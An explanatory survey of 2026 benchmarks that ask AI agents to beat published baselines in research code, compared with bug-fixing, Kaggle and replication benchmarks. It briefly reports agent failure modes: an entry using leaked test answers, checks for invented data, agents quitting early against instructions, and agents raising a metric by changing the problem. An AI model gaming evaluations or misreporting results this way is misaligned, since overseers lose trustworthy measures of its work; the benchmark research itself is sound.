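# Benchmarks that ask AI agents to beat published baselines in real research repositories, and what they measure

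## What these benchmarks ask an agent to do

Computer science researchers often start with the published code from someone else's project. They get it running, change one part, and measure whether the result is better than the original. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the field's research and development works this way. Five benchmarks from 2026 give this work to AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. In these benchmarks, the AI system receives a published project's code and has to produce a measurably better result without human help, within a limit on time or money.

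In these benchmarks, an agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, edit code and run commands over many steps without human guidance. The model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold, or harness, carries out its commands, returns the output and manages what stays in its limited memory. Some scaffolds also decide how to search among rival attempts. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) runs each model in two scaffolds, a standard one for tool use and one that branches into several lines of work, keeps the promising ones and backtracks from the others. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also counts the model's reasoning effort, a setting for how much it thinks before acting, as part of what it tests.

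The repository is the folder of code, settings and instructions released with a paper. A metric is a measure of how good a result is, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly or the average error of a forecast. The baseline is the result the agent must beat on that metric, either a published number or the measured result of existing code. The evaluator is the program that computes the deciding score.

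A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from the starting repository to the final submission. Every run has a budget, which may limit hours, money, computing power or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

### One task in detail

In DeltaML-Bench, the agent receives the research paper as a PDF, the repository, the dataset and the baseline number. One of the tasks concerns electrical transformers, the equipment that changes voltage in a power grid. The dataset, ETTh1, belongs to a collection that *Informer* (2020) introduced, with two years of readings from two counties in China. Each hourly record holds the temperature of a transformer's oil and six measures of electrical load. In *Adaptive Multi-Scale Decomposition Framework for Time Series Forecasting*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a model called AMD to forecast future readings from past ones.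 They reported a mean absolute error of 0.427 for forecasts covering the next 336 hours, or two weeks, and the agent has to achieve a lower error.

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the forecast and what actually happened:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value at step $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast, and $T$ is the number of steps. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes a common convention for these data, in which researchers rescale each series to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training period, then compute errors on the rescaled values. Under that convention, an error of 0.427 means that the forecasts miss by 0.427 standard deviations on average, whether the original readings were in degrees or kilowatts. If the readings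 followed a bell curve, always forecasting the average would give an error of about 0.8. AMD was only slightly ahead of its rivals. Among the ten methods Hu and colleagues compared in this setting, including their own, the runner-up had an error of 0.429 and the weakest had 0.469.

The agent works in a container (an isolated software environment) with one H100, a graphics processor used to train AI models. Moukpe and colleagues allow six hours per run in one set of experiments and twelve in another, with a cap of 100 million tokens. The agent can run shell commands and Python code, edit files and ask for intermediate scores. It can submit at any time, but only once, because the task then locks. The evaluator, a script named score.py, loads the solution and calls an evaluation function in the agent's code. It converts the result into a percentage improvement over the baseline, which would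 be about 6.3% for an error of 0.400.

The instructions in the AMD repository are brief. Hu and colleagues list the software to install and the data files to download, point to a folder of training scripts, and refer the reader to an appendix of the paper for the settings, so the agent needs the paper as well as the code. It would be sensible for the agent to first run the existing training script and check that it gives a result near 0.427, since an agent that cannot reproduce the old result will have trouble telling whether a change has helped.

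The next easiest things to change are the numerical settings. The published settings for ETTh1 include ten passes through the training data, batches of 128 examples, and a learning rate, which controls how much each correction changes the model. The agent could also change how much history the model sees before it makes a forecast. Hu and colleagues chose among six lengths between 96 and 720 hours, and they found that a longer history helped on a related dataset with readings every 15 minutes.

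A less obvious candidate is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. AMD trains mainly on squared error, but the task scores absolute error. When several outcomes are possible, the guess that minimises squared error is their mean, while the guess that minimises absolute error is their median. A few extreme readings can move the mean a long way but hardly move the median. An agent that notices the mismatch can train on absolute error directly, probably by editing a line or two, but it has to find out by experiment whether this lowers the error on the test months.

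Other changes go into the model itself, which has three main blocks:

- One block averages neighbouring hours to make coarser copies of each series, then mixes the slow patterns in those copies back into the detailed series.
- Another cuts the series into slices, 16 hours long in the ETTh1 settings, and relates each slice to earlier ones and, if the user wants it, to the other series.
- The last block holds eight small predictors and combines their forecasts with weights that depend on the input.

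Hu and colleagues noticed that adding predictors gradually reduced the error on weather data, but they stopped at eight because memory use and training time were growing. Their GPU had 32 GB of memory and the agent's has 80 GB, so the agent could reasonably try sixteen. It could also replace a block with one it writes itself.

Moukpe and colleagues do not assess novelty in DeltaML-Bench, so a better learning rate and a new architecture earn the same score if they reach the same error. The result must also pass checks for invented data and similar tricks.

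### The five benchmarks

DeltaML-Bench dates from August 2026 and has 48 tasks, each from a machine-learning paper published after January 2024. Almost half are about images, and the rest cover graphs and molecules, time series, tables and, in one task, text. Moukpe and colleagues started with about 380 candidates and had workers spend 15 to 20 minutes on each repository. They dropped those with missing data and those where training would not start or would have taken more than 24 hours.

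AI4AI-Bench, also from August 2026, is much smaller, with 10 repositories, each built around a different family of training algorithm. One fine-tunes a language model to write code, for example, and another removes weights from a finished model to make it smaller. The agent has four hours on one B300, a newer graphics processor than the H100, to improve the algorithm. It submits only source code. Chi and colleagues run that code from scratch for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model, so nothing the agent trained during its four hours carries over.

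Both of these benchmarks give the agent the paper's new method, but ResearchGym and FrontierCS 2 withhold it. For *ResearchGym* (February 2026), Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan picked five papers out of 1,387 that had earned distinctions at major AI conferences in 2025. They kept the data, evaluation scripts and older methods in each repository but removed the new method, which they use as a reference for the agent's work. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, usually one for each dataset or setting on which the original authors tested their idea. One task gives the agent 12 hours and $10 in model fees to find a better way of splitting materials-science text into tokens. Its 12 sub-tasks measure whether a model that uses the agent's method does better at jobs such as picking out named entities.

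FrontierCS 2, from October 2026, extends this kind of task beyond machine learning. Its 48 tasks span 13 domains of computer science, including databases, cryptography, networking and robotics. In all but one task, Mang and colleagues deleted the code that implements a paper's contribution and left everything it depends on in place. The agent has five hours to write a replacement that outperforms the original. One task gives the agent a video-generation repository that still has the names of the missing functions and the code that calls them, but not the functions' contents.

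*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is the largest, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, and it gives the agent the least freedom. The agent may edit only a marked region of the code that holds one component, such as a loss function or a block of a neural network. Its four tools let it edit the code, test it, undo an edit, and submit one of its earlier test results as final. Each task tests the new component in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, because Lyu and colleagues are looking for methods that generalize.

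The benchmarks also differ in how much access the agent has to the evaluator. ResearchGym lets the agent run the grading script itself, and in DeltaML-Bench the agent's own code takes part in the measurement. AI4AI-Bench and FrontierCS 2 decide the result with a held-out evaluation that the agent cannot test against. While it works, the agent can see only a development score, which comes from a measurement that is partial or takes fewer resources. In FrontierCS 2, the held-out evaluation uses new instances of the same problems, such as new database queries or new graphs.

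### Why researchers build them

These benchmarks all aim to measure how far AI can carry out research, in AI itself and in the rest of computer science, but their builders have different concerns. Garikaparthi and colleagues were responding to a growing number of systems whose developers say they automate research from start to finish. The developers support this with their own studies, so outsiders have no common yardstick. Lyu and colleagues want to separate the invention of methods from the engineering skill of tuning existing ones. Chi and colleagues are concerned with recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI system could improve the process that produces its successors. They focus on training algorithms because a better one would benefit every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. Mang and colleagues thought the existing tests of agents in real repositories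 were too narrow, since those that compared agents with published results mostly stayed within machine learning. Moukpe and colleagues have a more practical interest. An agent that can experiment in an untidy repository would make it easier to try out models and training choices, but it could also raise a metric in ways that make the experiment worthless. They designed their benchmark to look for both the ability to experiment and this kind of failure.

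## How beating a baseline differs from fixing bugs, winning competitions and replicating papers

Most machine-learning benchmarks are much simpler and test a finished model. AG News, a typical dataset, contains short news texts in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. A researcher trains a model on 120,000 of the texts, has it label another 7,600, and reports the share it gets right. The correct labels are already known, so scoring is quick and leaves little room for dispute.

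*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) turns the same data into a task for agents. It supplies a training script whose model labels 79.3% of the texts correctly and gives the agent 40 minutes to write a better one. The evaluator still uses the labels, but the agent now produces a training program, which has no answer key. The only way to grade the program is to run it and compare its model's accuracy with a reference score.

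It isn't obvious what score should count as success. Perfect accuracy is probably out of reach because some articles fit two categories, and nobody knows how close a 40-minute effort could come. Each benchmark's builders therefore have to choose a threshold. In DeltaML-Bench, any valid gain over the published result counts as a success.

Unlike a model labelling news texts, an agent also chooses what to try, how long to train, which results to trust and when to stop, so two agents with the same task may run quite different experiments. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pro² Agent* that automatic tests can check ordinary software, while AI research depends on training that is expensive and partly random. The experiments are also slow. In one set, Moukpe and colleagues gave each combination of model and scaffold four six-hour attempts at each of their 48 tasks. For each combination,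 that is up to 1,152 hours of computing, or 48 days on a single H100.

Several other kinds of benchmark also test agents on real code or research problems. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) groups some of them as ways to check whether an agent has really done science. These kinds of benchmark differ a good deal in what the agent starts with and what it has to achieve.

### Fixing bugs

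*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark for agents that write software, contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, the agent gets the project's code and an "issue", usually a user's bug report or feature request. It returns a patch, a set of edits to the code.

The tests that decide the result come from the project itself. Jimenez and colleagues looked for cases where a programmer had resolved an issue and changed the project's tests at the same time, and kept only those where at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. The agent's patch has to make those tests pass without breaking others that check the rest of the software (a median of 51 per task). It can differ from the programmer's fix.

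Much of the difficulty in fixing a bug is finding the right place to make the change. The average codebase has 438,000 lines, and the average human fix adds or removes 33 lines. Once the tests pass, the job is finished, and a more elegant patch scores no higher. An agent trying to lower a forecasting error gets no such signal, so it may stop just short of a much better result or spend five hours looking for one that does not exist.

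Agents have become very good at this kind of work. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 problems, according to Digital Applied (2026). An agent needs the same skills to get a neglected research repository running, but at that point it has only matched the baseline and still has to beat it.

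### Winning competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, in which teams try to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. The agent gets the competition's description and data and has 24 hours to return a file of predictions. It can check whether the file's format is valid, but the check does not give it a score.

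Chan and colleagues then look up where the score would have placed on the competition's original leaderboard. The agent succeeds if it wins a medal, with cut-offs that follow Kaggle's rules. In competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% get at least a bronze, but with 1,000 or more, only the top 10% do. This pass mark is based on how human competitors performed, so it is easier to interpret than a percentage gain over a baseline.

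The pass mark can be harsh or lenient, depending on who took part. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition on recognising cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 teams tied at a perfect 1.0, so a score of 0.99996 wins no medal. The difficulty also depends on the competition's age. One of the competitions, on identifying birds from sound recordings, dates from 2013. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agents often have newer technology than the human contestants had, so an agent could beat an old leaderboard just by using a modern pretrained model. That would be harder in DeltaML-Bench, where the papers date from 2024 or later.

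In 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. Some of the others stopped within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported medals in 70.7% of competitions with a 24-hour limit and 76.0% with 48 hours. Their agent tests explicit guesses about what limits its results and uses the findings to decide what to change next. Chen and colleagues ran it once per competition at each time limit, on a faster graphics processor than Chan and colleagues used.

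A few of the competitions have flaws that make very high scores hard to interpret. The top entry on the public leaderboard in *mle bench*, the benchmark's code repository, is 77.78%, dated February 2026, but that agent's developers disclosed that it used leaked test answers. The best entries without such a disclosure scored 61.33%. In one competition, on requests for free pizza, the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza, which reveals whether the request succeeded. Chan and colleagues have left such problems in place for now because fixing them would invalidate the existing entries.

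### Replicating papers

In a replication task, the agent tries to get the same results as a published paper. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from a major machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not look at their code. It has to write its own repository, including a script that runs all the experiments. *PaperBench* then runs this script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

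PaperBench breaks each paper down into small requirements, written with the help of that paper's authors, for a total of 8,316 across all the papers. Some requirements check whether the agent wrote the right code, some whether the code ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. For example, one result to match is that removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score. A language model judges whether each requirement is met, and the final score is a weighted average of these judgments. An agent can therefore earn a fair amount of credit without reproducing any results.

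The best agent in April 2025 scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, the agents wrote code quickly in the first hour and then levelled off, while the humans started slowly and kept improving.

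*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer replication benchmark that uses different papers. It tested ten agents in October 2026 on 93 tasks from 12 areas of science. The best agent earned 59.08% in partial credit but fully reproduced only 13 tasks (13.98%). Wu and colleagues found that agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but then failed when validating the results. Because the two figures are so far apart, a replication score is hard to interpret without knowing whether it gives partial credit or counts only full reproductions.

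Replicating a paper and improving on it are hard for different reasons. In PaperBench, an agent starts with no code but knows what result it should get. In DeltaML-Bench, it starts with working or nearly working code and has to find a result that the paper does not contain.

### Restoring removed code

AutoExperiment gives agents a task between running someone's code and rewriting it from scratch. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) selected 85 functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, from the repositories of four papers. For each task, they remove one or more functions from the code and the numerical results from the paper. They then give the agent the paper, the remaining code and the command that runs the experiment. The agent has to write the missing code, run the experiment and report the results. It passes if every result is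 within 5% of what the original code produces.

The number of missing functions, $n$, sets the difficulty. With one function missing, the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time. With two missing, it passed 9.6% of the time, and with five, most agents had pass rates close to zero. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that the task gets much harder as it approaches full replication.

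However, multiplying probabilities explains much of the drop. If an agent gets one function right with probability $p$, and its successes are independent, it gets all $n$ right with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.365$, that is about 13% for two functions and under 1% for five. The observed 9.6% is a little lower than 13%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation predicts 10.1%, and the observed rate is also 9.6%. So the steep fall is fairly weak evidence that larger gaps are harder for reasons beyond the number of functions.

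In a different experiment, Kim and colleagues took the paper away from an agent that used GPT-4o. With one function missing, its pass rate fell only from 35.3% to 34.1%, because the surrounding code often made clear what the function had to do. With four functions missing, the agent failed completely without the paper. An agent may therefore be able to fill a small gap by reading the neighbouring code, but it has to work from the description of the method to fill a large one.

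The table compares these four tasks with the improvement task in DeltaML-Bench.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What it returns | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | An issue and the project's code | A patch | All the relevant tests pass |
| MLE-bench | A competition's description and data | A file of predictions | A score that would have won a medal |
| PaperBench | A paper without its code | A new repository that runs the experiments | Agreement with the paper, with partial credit |
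| AutoExperiment | A paper without its results, and code with functions missing | The missing functions and the results | Every result within 5% of the original |
| DeltaML-Bench | A paper, its code, its data and the baseline | Code that gives a better result | Any valid gain over the baseline |

### An early version of the improvement task

Benchmarks have asked agents to improve existing code since at least 2023, when Huang, Vora and colleagues put together the 13 tasks in *MLAgentBench*. In one, the agent gets a script that trains a small image classifier and has to raise the classifier's accuracy. Others involve predicting house prices, training a language model on a limited amount of text, or making a program run faster. An attempt succeeds if it improves on the starter code's result by at least 10%.

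Most of these tasks lack a research repository. They mostly consist of a single script, as *FML-bench* (2025) points out, so the agent has little to explore or repair. The starter code usually implements a simple model that nobody had published as an advance. Some tasks have no baseline, and the agent writes everything itself. Experiments take minutes, so the agent has little need to ration them. Later benchmarks allowed more time, up to eight hours in RE-Bench.

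The 10% rule also requires a weak baseline. If a classifier is already 92% accurate, a 10% gain would take it past 100%. Published methods often have this little room to improve, so a benchmark built on them has to count much smaller gains, which are harder to distinguish from luck.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. An agent that used Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, succeeded in 37.5% of attempts on average. It always succeeded at predicting house prices, a popular exercise for beginners, but in only 0 to 25% of attempts on the newer competitions and the language-model task. Huang and colleagues chose tasks of different ages partly because an agent's training data might include solutions to the older ones.

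### Borderline cases

Suppose a Kaggle competition gives the agent a working script to start from. If the agent only has to beat the script's score, the task has the form of an improvement task, like those of Huang and colleagues and of Kampa and colleagues. If the agent still needs a medal, it is in the same competition with a head start, because the script's score doesn't affect how the result is judged.

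It may still be a much easier task than beating a published result. Kampa and colleagues also use ETTh1, the electrical-transformer data from the DeltaML-Bench example, but their baseline is DLinear, a deliberately simple starting point that splits each series into a trend and a remainder and forecasts each with a single linear layer. In DeltaML-Bench the agent has to beat AMD, a more elaborate model that its designers had already tuned to get the best result they could. The two scores are not directly comparable because the forecasting windows and error measures differ.

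The other awkward case is a task like those in FrontierCS 2, where the agent must replace deleted code with code that outperforms the original. The starting point looks like AutoExperiment's, and much of the early work is probably similar, since the agent has to work out what the missing part did before it can do it better. But the two benchmarks reward different results. A replacement that gives a 10% better result than the original succeeds in FrontierCS 2 but fails in AutoExperiment, which requires a result within 5% of the original's.

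*NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark built on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, makes a similar distinction. The agent must solve a paper's scientific problem independently, and the target is to match or surpass the paper's best reported result. Because matching is enough, an agent that rediscovered the paper's own method could do well, whereas in FrontierCS 2 a perfect copy of the deleted code would only tie with the original.

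## What counts as the baseline

In the electrical-transformer task, the agent has to get the forecasting error below 0.427, the figure that Hu and colleagues reported. The released code may not give exactly that figure on the agent's machine. Let $B$ be the published error, $R$ the error that the unchanged code gives when someone runs it again, and $A$ the error of the agent's version. The measured improvement then has two parts:

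$$B - A = (B - R) + (R - A)$$

Only $R - A$ is the agent's own work. The other part, $B - R$, is the reproduction gap, and it can help or hurt the agent. If the unchanged code gives an error of 0.440 and the agent lowers it to 0.430, the agent has improved the code by 0.010 but still fails. If the unchanged code gives 0.415 and the agent makes it worse, at 0.420, the agent still gets credit for a 1.6% improvement.

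The five benchmarks set the baseline in different ways, and their builders checked different things before accepting a task.

| Benchmark | What the agent must beat | What the builders confirmed first |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaML-Bench | The number printed in the paper | Training starts |
| AI4AI-Bench | The repository's own code, run again | The metric is reproducible within half a day |
| ResearchGym | The best older method in the paper | The withheld method still gives its reported scores |
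| MLS-Bench | The best of at least three methods rebuilt in the task's code | Each method reaches its published performance |
| FrontierCS 2 | The authors' deleted code | That code runs on the paper's workloads |

### The number printed in the paper

Moukpe and colleagues use the published figure directly as the baseline. They found their tasks through Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and datasets and listed the reported results, so each candidate task came with a number to beat. Meta shut the site down in July 2025, so adding tasks in the same way now requires an archived copy or another index.

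About one in eight candidates passed the human check, in which a worker spent 15 to 20 minutes confirming that training started on a single GPU. The worker could rarely have confirmed the published number in that time, because the rules allowed training to take up to 24 hours.

Released code can start training and still miss the number in its paper for ordinary reasons. The published number may come from the best run, the repository may be missing a setting, or newer versions of the software libraries may behave differently.

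Some failures in DeltaML-Bench are hard to interpret. Agents attempted each task 24 times, across two models, two scaffolds and two time limits, and never succeeded on seven of the tasks. Two of the seven use CIFAR-10, a much-studied set of small photographs. Good methods already label well over 90% of them correctly, so there may be little left to gain. In other cases, the released code may never reach the published figure. Running the unchanged code to the end would help distinguish these explanations.

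Some successes are just as puzzling. In the electrical-transformer task, GPT-5 in the search-based scaffold succeeded in both of its 12-hour runs, with an average gain of 40.5%. That implies an error of about 0.254, far below that of any of the ten methods Hu and colleagues compared. GPT-5's gain per successful run, calculated by dividing its average gain by its success rate, also hardly varies across scaffolds and time limits, staying between 40% and 44%.

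DeltaML-Bench has a second task with the same data and the same 336-hour window, but its baseline comes from a paper on a model called SOFTS. GPT-5 with the same scaffold beat that baseline too in both 12-hour runs, by 1.8% on average. If GPT-5 had found a way to cut forecasting errors by 40% on the first task, it would probably have gained more than that on the second. More likely, the runs on the first task measured something different from what Hu and colleagues measured, such as a shorter window or one series instead of all seven. Using a published number as the baseline can't rule out such a mismatch, because nobody measured that number with the program that scores the agent.

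A published baseline also need not be the best result available. Three of the tasks use Kvasir-SEG, a set of images in which a model has to outline growths in the bowel. None of the 24 runs beat the published figure for a model called EMCAD. GPT-5 in the search-based scaffold beat the published figure for another model, YOLO-SAM 2, by an average of 6.5% in its 12-hour runs. An agent can therefore beat one paper's number while remaining behind other work on the same data, including later papers.

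*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) also compares agents with published machine-learning results, as Mang and colleagues note. Lyu and colleagues list it as having 20 tasks, with the state of the art as the reference. Choosing the best known result makes it less likely that someone has already surpassed the baseline, at least when the benchmark is new, but it doesn't remove the reproduction gap.

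### The repository's own code, run again

Chi and colleagues avoid the gap by ignoring the published number, so the agent has to beat $R$ instead of $B$. For each of the eight tasks that involve training, they run the repository's unchanged code for up to twelve hours on the same kind of hardware as the agent's submission, then score both with the same evaluator on the same data. For the other two tasks, which involve averaging several models and removing weights from a single model, they run the existing recipe.

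A repository qualified only if it contained a training algorithm that its authors actually use, rather than a tutorial or a toy, and came with a fixed starting model. Its metric also had to be reproducible within half a day on one B300, so that the code could feasibly be rerun for every submission.

A win in AI4AI-Bench means that the agent's code produces a better model than the existing code does under identical conditions. This is a cleaner comparison than the one in DeltaML-Bench, but it doesn't show whether the agent has improved on the paper's results. The original authors may have trained for longer or on more processors. If their code does worse when rerun under a twelve-hour limit, an agent can beat the rerun and still fall short of the published result.

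The existing code may also be a poor solution to the benchmark's task. The OWL repository, for example, removes weights from a trained language model. The task requires removing about 70% of them, and the repository's method does this in a single pass without further training. Chi and colleagues measure the damage by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to real text. The repository's method scores 53.4, and the best submissions reached 13.0.

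Some of this improvement came from changing the problem. One submission used a different rule to choose which weights to remove, then trained the remaining ones to imitate the original model. The benchmark allows this, but the baseline method was designed to work without training. A researcher who wants to shrink a model quickly might still prefer the baseline.

Something similar happened with RAGEN, a repository for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. The task is to solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The existing code solved 17% of the test puzzles, while five configurations (combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort) solved all of them. The agents in those five generated puzzles, worked out the best moves and trained the model to copy them. This is a sensible way to solve Sokoban, but it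 doesn't improve the repository's reinforcement learning.

The difficulty of beating the existing code varies widely between repositories, but a count of wins gives every win the same weight. Of the 29 configurations, 27 beat the OWL baseline. Only two beat the baseline on OpenR1, which fine-tunes a model to write code, and the better of them raised the share of passing solutions from 0.127 to 0.138.

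### Older methods, with the new one withheld

In ResearchGym, the agent tries to beat the older methods that a research paper used for comparison. Garikaparthi and colleagues give the agent these methods' scores, and it succeeds if it beats the best one on the task's main sub-task. They withhold the paper's own method, whose score is a second, usually higher mark that shows how far the human researchers got.

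The 1,387 candidate papers were too many to read, so the researchers had GPT-5 fill in a structured summary of each, including whether the code was public and how much graphics memory the experiments needed. They checked 100 of these summaries by hand. They then dropped surveys, theoretical papers, papers without public code or data, and papers whose experiments needed more than 24 GB of graphics memory. They reviewed the remaining 90 by hand and kept five.

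Some of the late rejections show how easily a baseline can become meaningless on different equipment. One paper reported delays and memory use on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for running models inside devices. Those numbers would not have predicted performance on the A100, the much larger processor that ResearchGym uses. Another paper needed language models that did not fit in the allowed memory. Compressing the models would have made them fit, but it would also have changed how well the older methods worked.

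Removing a method from a repository is hard because it leaves traces in shared functions, settings files and option names. Two of the researchers compared their edited versions and settled the doubtful cases by hand. They also tried to automate the removal with AI agents, which did it poorly.

Garikaparthi and colleagues sometimes had to leave clues to the withheld method. In a task on learning new categories without forgetting old ones, that method builds on LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. They kept the general LoRA code because it was relevant to the baselines, though they recognised that it could steer agents towards similar ideas.

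When tested with the withheld method put back, each stripped repository reproduced the original paper's scores with small deviations. This is much stronger evidence that a repository works than seeing training start, because it suggests that the data, evaluation scripts and software still work as they did for the original paper.

The older methods' scores are less reliable because they come from the source papers, whose authors had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune its rivals. Research elsewhere in machine learning suggests that this can matter a great deal. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and comparatively simple techniques often outperformed six of those.

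*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Papers in this field had reported large advances, but a comparison under the same conditions showed marginal improvement at best over several years.

An agent in ResearchGym might therefore beat the baseline by tuning an older method better than the paper's authors did. The improvement would be real, but it would be weak evidence that the agent can invent a method.

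In some tasks, the best older method and the withheld method have very similar scores. Garikaparthi and colleagues say they excluded some papers whose new method was only a point or two better than the best older one. But in the category-learning task, the best older method has an accuracy of 86.75% and the withheld method 88.01%. In the materials-science task, one of the two main scores rises only from 84.40 to 85.35. With such small margins, a slight difference in measurement or ordinary variation between runs could put an agent above either score.

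### Several strong methods in the same code

MLS-Bench checks its baselines the most thoroughly. Lyu and colleagues rebuild at least three strong methods, including the best they can reproduce, inside the part of the code that the agent may edit. The agent can read all the implementations.

These methods also determine how much of the code the agent may change, because the editable region has to be just wide enough to implement every established strong method for the problem. Lyu and colleagues then check that each method reaches its published performance when implemented within that region. If one does not, they reject the setup and revise it, since the region may be too narrow or the surrounding code may be faulty.

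If the task is to design a better loss function, the agent can write any loss that fits in the editable region, but it cannot change the number of passes through the data or the batch size, which are the same for every method. Tasks that involve the model's structure also limit the number of trainable parameters. The agent therefore can't beat the baselines by building a larger model or training it for longer.

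Many published experiments are too expensive to repeat for every submission, so Lyu and colleagues shrink some of them. They accept a smaller version only if the existing methods rank in the same order as in the published results. They shrink the experiments as little as they can, because some methods help small models but not large ones.

Keeping the order is a reasonable test, but it covers only existing methods. An agent's new loss function could beat X, Y and Z in the small experiment and lose to all three in the full one. Testing every task in at least three settings reduces this risk, especially when the settings include models of different sizes.

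A win in MLS-Bench is still easier to interpret than a win over a result reported in a paper, because the agent has beaten methods that demonstrably work in the same code under the same training conditions. There may be no single method to beat, since different baselines can be best on different datasets. The main weakness is that a baseline has to be reproducible, so if the strongest method in a field has no usable code or needs more computing power than is available, the agent faces a weaker one.

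### The authors' deleted code

In FrontierCS 2, the baseline is the code that Mang and colleagues removed from the repository. They keep it as a private patch that they can restore, and run it on the original paper's workloads to set a threshold for each metric. The judging system usually measures the original code again during each agent's run, so that both versions run on the same hardware.

The video-generation task mentioned earlier, for example, comes from SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up attention, the step in which a model relates each part of a video to the others. SVG-EAR computes some of these relations exactly and estimates the rest. Mang and colleagues deleted the class that does this and three of its routines. The routines take existing groups of similar parts, average each group, choose which pairs of groups to compute exactly, then compute those pairs and estimate the rest.

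The agent's replacement has to meet four conditions on every test clip:

- It takes at most 0.96 times as long as the original code.
- Its PSNR, which measures how closely the pixels match those of a video made with full attention, stays within 0.25 decibels of the original's value.
- Its SSIM, a measure of similarity in structure, stays within 0.01.
- Its LPIPS, in which a neural network estimates how different two images look to a person, stays within 0.005.

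A perfect copy of the deleted code would fail because it would be no faster than the original. The quality limits stop the agent from gaining speed by making worse videos. Most runs were faster than the original on every clip, but none met all the quality limits. GPT-6 Astra came closest. On average, its videos were closer than the original's to those made with full attention, but it failed on image quality in two clips.

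A pass in FrontierCS 2 therefore means that the agent has beaten the researchers' own working code, on problems the researchers chose, without falling short on any metric. One of the 48 tasks, Structured LWE, has no deleted code to beat. Instead, the agent attacks 200 published instances of a cryptographic problem, and any secret that meets the published conditions counts.

*RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) also builds tasks from papers in many fields, but Mang and colleagues point out that its baseline is an agent's own reimplementation of the paper's method. It can therefore use papers without released code, but the reimplementation may be worse than the original. Wu and colleagues found that agents still seldom reproduce a paper in full, so such a baseline needs careful checking against the published results.

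Even a paper's original code can make for an uneven comparison if it was designed to do more than the task measures. Another FrontierCS 2 task uses as its baseline BBQ, a circuit that selects which data packet a network device sends next. Claude Opus 5.5 passed with a faster design, but on the largest test its circuit took up more of the chip than the other passing agents' circuits. It also can't handle queues as large as those BBQ was built for. The task measures only speed and correctness, so neither drawback affected the result.

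The age of the code matters too. Most FrontierCS 2 tasks come from papers published since 2020, but one uses a 2017 program for comparing DNA sequences and another uses a 2008 method for generating software tests. Researchers may well have found better approaches to these problems since then. The agent cannot look them up because its sandbox has no internet access, though the model may have learned about them in training.

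## Telling a real improvement from noise and repeated tries

Even when the baseline comes from the right code on the right machine, an agent can beat it without finding a better method, because training a model involves chance. The random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed can move the final accuracy by a few tenths of a point. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues found that the sample of data, the initial weights and the choice of numerical settings all markedly affect results.

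Agents usually try many variants and keep the best, which favours variants that scored well by luck. Noise would be a minor problem if the agent trained and submitted only one model.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a classifier has an average accuracy of 90.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds, and the results follow a bell curve. An agent tries $n$ changes, none of which has any real effect. On average, the best result will be

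$$E[\max] = \mu + c_n\sigma, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it that lies below $x$. For ten tries, $c_{10}$ is about 1.54, so the best result is about 0.46 points above the mean.

| Tries | Average lead of the best result over the mean | Chance that at least one result beats 90.3% |
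|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 16% |
| 3 | 0.25 points | 40% |
| 10 | 0.46 points | 82% |
| 30 | 0.61 points | 99% |
| 100 | 0.75 points | over 99.9% |

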